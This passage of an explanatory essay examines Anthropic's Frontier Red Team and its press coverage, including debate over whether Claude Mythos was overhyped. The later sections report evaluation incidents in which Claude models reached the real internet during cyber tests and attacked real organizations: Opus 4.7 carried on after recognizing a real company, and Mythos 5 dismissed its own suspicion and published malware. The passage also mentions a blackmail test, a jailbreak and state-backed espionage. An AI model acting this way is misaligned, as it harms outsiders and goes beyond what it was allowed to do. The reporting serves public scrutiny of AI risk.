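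Cooper then turned from experiments to criminal uses of Claude. Days before the broadcast, Anthropic had disclosed that hackers it believed were backed by China had used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. The company called this the first documented large-scale AI cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention". In August it had reported misuse by criminals and North Korea. Amodei told Cooper that Anthropic had detected these operations and shut them down.

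CBS covered the espionage case in the same short report as Graham's locked-out owner, the vending machine and Kyle, though it did not present the case as the red team's work. These examples differ greatly as evidence. The hackers had real targets, whereas Graham's owner was imaginary and Kyle was a character in a staged test. The espionage was the best evidence in the program that people would misuse Claude, but it did not show whether Claude would act against its users. It also had no bearing on biological weapons, the risk that Graham had put first.

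### How the story changed in retelling

Websites retold the broadcast within hours, sometimes inaccurately. Techdatorom (2025) gave the least accurate account of the red team, though the rest of its article follows CBS's text closely.

| Subject | CBS News | Techdatorom |
|---|---|---|
| The number 60 | About 60 research teams across Anthropic | A Frontier Red Team of "roughly 60 experts" |
| Biological weapons | The team tests whether Claude could help make one | Claude "can be pushed toward blackmail or bioweapon schematics" |
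| The blackmail | Batson's team think they know the cause | Batson "traced the flaw" |
| Founders who left OpenAI | Amodei and six others, including his sister | Amodei, his sister and six others |
| Amodei's staff meetings | Twice a month | Weekly |

The first error put the team at about four times the size Goldman had found in September. The second is more serious, because CBS's written accounts describe no demonstration of Claude producing plans for a biological weapon. The team investigates whether Claude could do this, but Techdatorom reported it as a result.

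Video Highlight's summary misspells Amodei's name and states that Anthropic has faced scrutiny over "allegations of blackmail and involvement in cyber attacks". This comes close to accusing the company of behavior its researchers found in a test. Anthropic chose to publish both the blackmail study and the espionage report, but the summary makes them look like scandals that others exposed.

### "Safety theater"

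CBS wrote that some in Silicon Valley call Amodei an alarmist and say he is overhyping AI's risks "to boost Anthropic's reputation and business". Cooper told him that some people regard the company's approach as "safety theater", a show of caution that helps sales. Amodei answered that "some of the things just can be verified now", while others will depend on the future. He added that Anthropic would not always be right but was "calling it as best we can".

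Researchers outside Anthropic can build their own version of the blackmail test and run it on models they have access to. They cannot do the same with the CBRN results, some of which Anthropic keeps secret, and the public knew of the espionage mainly from the company's own account. Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could only be checked as time passed.

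According to Video Highlight, Amodei also argued that AI companies must discuss dangers openly to avoid the mistakes of the tobacco and opioid industries. This explains why a company might publicize unwelcome findings, but it does not fully answer his critics, who complained that Anthropic talked about dangers too much.

The libertarian magazine Reason criticized the interview that week. Its article *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) describes Amodei's reply to Cooper as an equivocation, but quotes only the part about not always being right. It omits his statement that people could already verify some of the claims, which was the more substantial half of the answer.

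Most of Reason's argument concerned jobs, not the red team's tests. The magazine quoted Robert Atkinson, who leads a technology policy think tank, as saying that the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal only about six weeks of normal labor turnover. It also conceded that employment had fallen 6 percent since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Reason's other objection was more relevant to the team's work. It argued that AI rules would favor Anthropic and other rich companies that can afford to comply, and would keep new competitors out. A law requiring safety tests would cost Anthropic little, because it already employs people to run them. Whether the cost to smaller companies would be justified depends on how real the dangers are, and Reason did not examine the evidence on that.

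Amodei told Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always favored regulation. Cooper then asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to the Fortune article *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2025). "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. The disarming answer also strengthened his case for regulation, which his critics thought would benefit his company.

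The sharpest attack Rogelberg reports was on the espionage disclosure. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut had expressed alarm about it on X, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, told him: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun claimed that Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published such models, which anyone can download and run, so LeCun also had an interest in the matter.

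LeCun's objection does not fit this case well. The hackers used Claude, which Anthropic runs on its own service, so a ban on open-source models would not have stopped them. The case could still be used to argue against such models, because Anthropic could watch for misuse and cut the hackers off, and no company can do that once people run a model on their own computers. In the remarks Rogelberg quotes, LeCun does not say what was dubious about the report. Kevin Mandia, a prominent security expert, had predicted earlier in 2025 that the first attack by AI agents would come within 12 to 18 months, so the event itself was not far-fetched. Anthropic did not immediately answer Rogelberg's request for comment.

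Rogelberg updated the article in February 2026, shortly after Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic. His resignation letter lent the charge of safety theater some support from inside the company, describing constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". The letter suggested that Anthropic might fail to act on dangers it believed in, not that it had invented them. Amodei partly agreed, saying on a podcast the same month that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder to bear.

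## Claude Mythos and the charge of hype in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding software flaws and turning them into attacks. This was the leap in hacking that Graham had forecast the previous August. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to selected organizations so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. In *The week that changed AI*, a reconstruction for Fortune, Herrera and Nolan (2026) count 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, and some 40 more software companies that joined later.

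### What reporters could check in April

Journalists had to rely on Anthropic, the partners it had picked and a few outside testers. Two days after the announcement, in PBS News Hour's *Anthropic’s new AI model raises fears about high-tech risks* (2026), Geoff Bennett cited Graham's suggestion that a full release could force software updates everywhere as weaknesses came to light, and asked whether Graham was overstating the danger.

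His guest was Gerrit De Vynck, who covers AI for the Washington Post. De Vynck called the scenario possible but hard to judge, since almost nobody outside the partner companies had used the model. He said AI companies had called their own products frightening before, and that doing so was "great marketing". But he thought Anthropic's concerns were genuine, and he noted that some independent security experts with access to Mythos supported the company's account.

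PBS discussed Graham's claim for about six minutes without him. Fox Business interviewed him for nearly 17 minutes on April 24 in *Anthropic’s Logan Graham addresses Mythos investigation and the future of cybersecurity* (2026). He returned to the program in July and said that Glasswing had given defenders a "head start" and called it a major success. Fox Business' written account of that interview, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, gives no figures for flaws found or repaired.

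The British government also tested the model. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as "a step up" over earlier models, with significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. Tom Quinn, who covered the results for the news site Digit, wrote that it was too early to judge because the institute could not tell whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. The accounts are compatible. Mythos broke into vulnerable practice networks much faster than a person could, which is worrying for the owners of such networks but proves little about well-defended ones.

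### The case against Anthropic

When LeCun and Huang dismissed Anthropic's warnings in 2025, anyone could use the company's best model and form an opinion. Mythos made the charge of hype harder to answer. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising it as the most powerful, and withholding the model keeps customers and journalists from testing that claim. Even the favorable reports came from organizations that Anthropic had chosen to give access to Mythos, and for which it had set aside up to $100 million in free credits.

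In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a skeptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The skeptic did not doubt all the results, but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped it. Marcus was less dismissive, and stressed that an AI can cause harm without general intelligence.

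The company's finances added to the suspicion. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*, Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, called for a coordinated slowdown among AI companies on June 5, and released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on June 9. (The article's closing lines contradict this timeline by putting the filing after the release.) Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had also just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It is hard to see withholding Mythos as a great sacrifice, although investors may have been paying for the model's abilities rather than the fear around it.

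Cal Newport, a computer science professor, made a moral argument against the AI companies in a June essay for the New York Times, "Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Has to Stop". In *Dear AI Companies*, a summary on his website, he names an Anthropic paper on self-improving AI as the last straw. He compares the paper to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist.

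Newport then argues that the warnings are indefensible whether or not the companies believe them. If they believe their products might devastate the economy or the species, he says, they must stop at once and do everything they can to stop their rivals. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that Anthropic's conduct can look "crazy or lying or both" and still be consistent. The conduct is consistent if the company's leaders think that others will build dangerous AI anyway and that a careful company can do more good at the front of the race than outside it. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan reasoned this way when he told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

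Newport's dilemma leaves out this third possibility, though he mocks it in the Ford comparison. The disagreement is about whether one company's withdrawal would reduce the danger. Anthropic has done part of what Newport demands by calling for a coordinated slowdown, apparently in the paper he objected to, but it did not offer to stop alone. Its reasoning is also convenient, because it supports the most profitable course, and any company could use it.

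Newport's comparison fits the paper on self-improvement better than it fits Mythos. A carmaker that discovered a fire risk, kept the truck off the market and told mechanics first would be acting responsibly, provided the risk was real. A reader of Newport's website made the related point that fossil fuel companies had behaved worse by hiding the harm their products did. Neither Newport's argument nor Toner's settles whether Mythos was as capable as Anthropic said.

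### Epoch AI's review

By late spring, opinion on that question had split. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin answered critics who thought Anthropic had confused the press and his own organization, 80,000 Hours, into exaggerating. He described himself as "50/50". Some skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

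The research group Epoch AI made the most careful attempt to settle the matter in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on June 11, 2026. The report distinguishes finding a vulnerability (a weakness in software) from writing an exploit (code or input that uses a known weakness to crash a program or take control of it). Anthropic's announcement had mentioned these two skills together, and an attacker needs both.

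For exploits, Epoch AI combined the results of about 15 sets of tests into a single index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, so on the earlier trend a model this good would have arrived around November 2026. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

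The review also explains why the two models had seemed equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a stronger one. Many of the tests were also too easy to show differences between the best models. On one of the British institute's harder simulations, the stronger version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

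Two tests in the review, both with scores reported by Anthropic, give a sense of the size of the gains.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a simulated attack from start to finish | 16.6% | 29.2% | 36.7% |
| Finding a flaw and using it to crash a program | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80% |

Epoch AI had weaker evidence on how well models find flaws, because no public test was still hard enough to measure this. Epoch instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organizations. The total was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. The rise may not be due to Mythos alone, because Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognize several of the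 flaws Anthropic had showcased.

The software library curl is heavily audited, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos arrived. Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Mozilla, a Glasswing partner, was more impressed and compared the model to elite security researchers, though Mythos found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI thought the main practical gains were fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious.

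Epoch AI concluded that the abilities of the Mythos models "aren't just 'hype'". Its index depends partly on scores published by the AI companies, and one of the tests behind the jump was Anthropic's own, but the British institute's results support the same conclusion. The review also shows that the coverage put misplaced emphasis on finding software flaws, a skill for which the evidence of a leap is weaker. On PBS, De Vynck described Mythos mainly as a machine for finding gaps in software, and The Next Web highlighted the thousands of unknown flaws it had discovered.

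### The June restrictions

The day Epoch AI published its review, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 ignore its safeguards (a jailbreak). Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a new version that still lacked those safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. As far as reporters knew, the government had never before forced a leading AI company to shut off a model.

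Anthropic's defense was awkward because it had warned in April that Mythos was exceptionally dangerous. It now said that the jailbreak was narrow and that other available models could do the same things. In PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that many security experts who had seen Amazon's report agreed and considered the order an overreaction. Officials took a position closer to Anthropic's original one. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), an administration official had said that other models did not pose the same risk because they had not reached Mythos' level.

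Both of Anthropic's statements could be true, since a jailbreak might expose only a small, ordinary part of what a powerful model can do. The public could not check this either, because few details of Amazon's finding had come out.

Graham entered the story when officials told Axios that the Commerce Department would meet him and two colleagues, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, on June 15 (*They screwed us*, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who comments on AI, noted that Graham had previously advised the British prime minister and thought this political experience significant. The press did not establish what Graham said in Washington or whether it helped. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, from early July, credits the policy chief Sarah Heck and the co-founder Tom Brown with growing roles in the talks but does not mention Graham. The models returned on July 1,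 after government testers had rejected Anthropic's initial changes and asked for more.

The affair complicates the claim that Anthropic spreads fear to obtain favorable rules. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had accused the company in October 2025 of "regulatory capture" through "fear-mongering". If that was the strategy, it backfired when the government took the danger seriously and removed Anthropic's best products from the market for nearly three weeks. The removal doesn't prove that the warnings were sincere, since a company can exaggerate a danger and misjudge how officials will react. The warnings also weren't the only cause of the removal. Herrera and Nolan describe months of conflict over a Pentagon contract and official anger that Anthropic had expanded the list of organizations with access to Mythos.

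### From the studio to real systems

On July 23, Graham told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that one day the threats in research studies "might actually show up in the real world". He added that models were already doing "weird things sometimes" inside real companies, though the written account includes no example.

Bartiromo had asked about the blackmail test, and Graham called it a good indicator of abilities "just now becoming real". Fox Business wrote that the models in that test had gone beyond their permissions to get into emails, but in the version CBS showed, the researchers had given Claude control of the email account. Fox Business also wrote that Anthropic first saw in April 2026 that a model could start to attack people's devices, which overlooks the espionage campaign the company had disclosed in November 2025.

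Graham's prediction was already coming true when he made it. Two days before the interview, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on the day of the interview and had stopped all its cyber evaluations by that night.

Anthropic published the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems, which belonged to three organizations. Claude was attempting capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular, an outside testing company. According to its instructions, it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude reached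 the internet and attacked real targets as if they were part of the exercise.

Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company and carried on.
- Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea. Malicious software that it published ran on 15 real systems.
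- An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped.

After a correction, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* covered the cause and the damage accurately. An editor's note clarifies that the models had not "escaped", because nobody had closed the connection. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* used that word and attributed it to Anthropic. Axios reported that the research model had stopped, but was too kind in omitting that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing a real target, which is the most troubling fact in Anthropic's account.

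Anthropic at first blamed the test setup more than the models. In a later, harsher assessment, it found that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and had shown "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company considered these cases more serious than similar behavior it had reported before. It also gave METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to its transcripts and staff for a review.

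The incidents support the warnings about autonomy. Claude attacked a real company while pursuing an assigned task, although nobody had asked it to, much as Graham had feared. The incidents are weaker evidence for the warnings about hacking skill, because Claude succeeded with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords rather than the advanced exploits that had made Mythos famous.

They also damage confidence in the testing, more in its safety than in its results. Six faulty runs out of 141,006 would hardly change a model's scores. But Anthropic runs these tests without the filters and monitoring it uses for public models, so a sealed environment is the main protection for everyone else. The environment had been unsealed since at least April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. Anthropic did not say in its July account which of its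 teams had run the evaluations.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* revived the charge of hype by asking in its headline whether the disclosure was "real worry or marketing". Marketing seems an unlikely motive, since Anthropic was admitting that its own carelessness had harmed outsiders. But the company also listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and most of these differences favored Anthropic.

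### Biology in September

Biological weapons returned to the news on September 10, when the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*. Zimmermann (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed possible misuse of this kind and said that no company had yet made such evidence public. The headline is more definite than Anthropic's phrase, "potential misuse".

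Zimmermann's headline and summary credit Anthropic with the disclosure and do not name the Frontier Red Team. The team's evals measure how much Claude could help someone with a weapon, while signs of attempted misuse indicate only that some people want that help.
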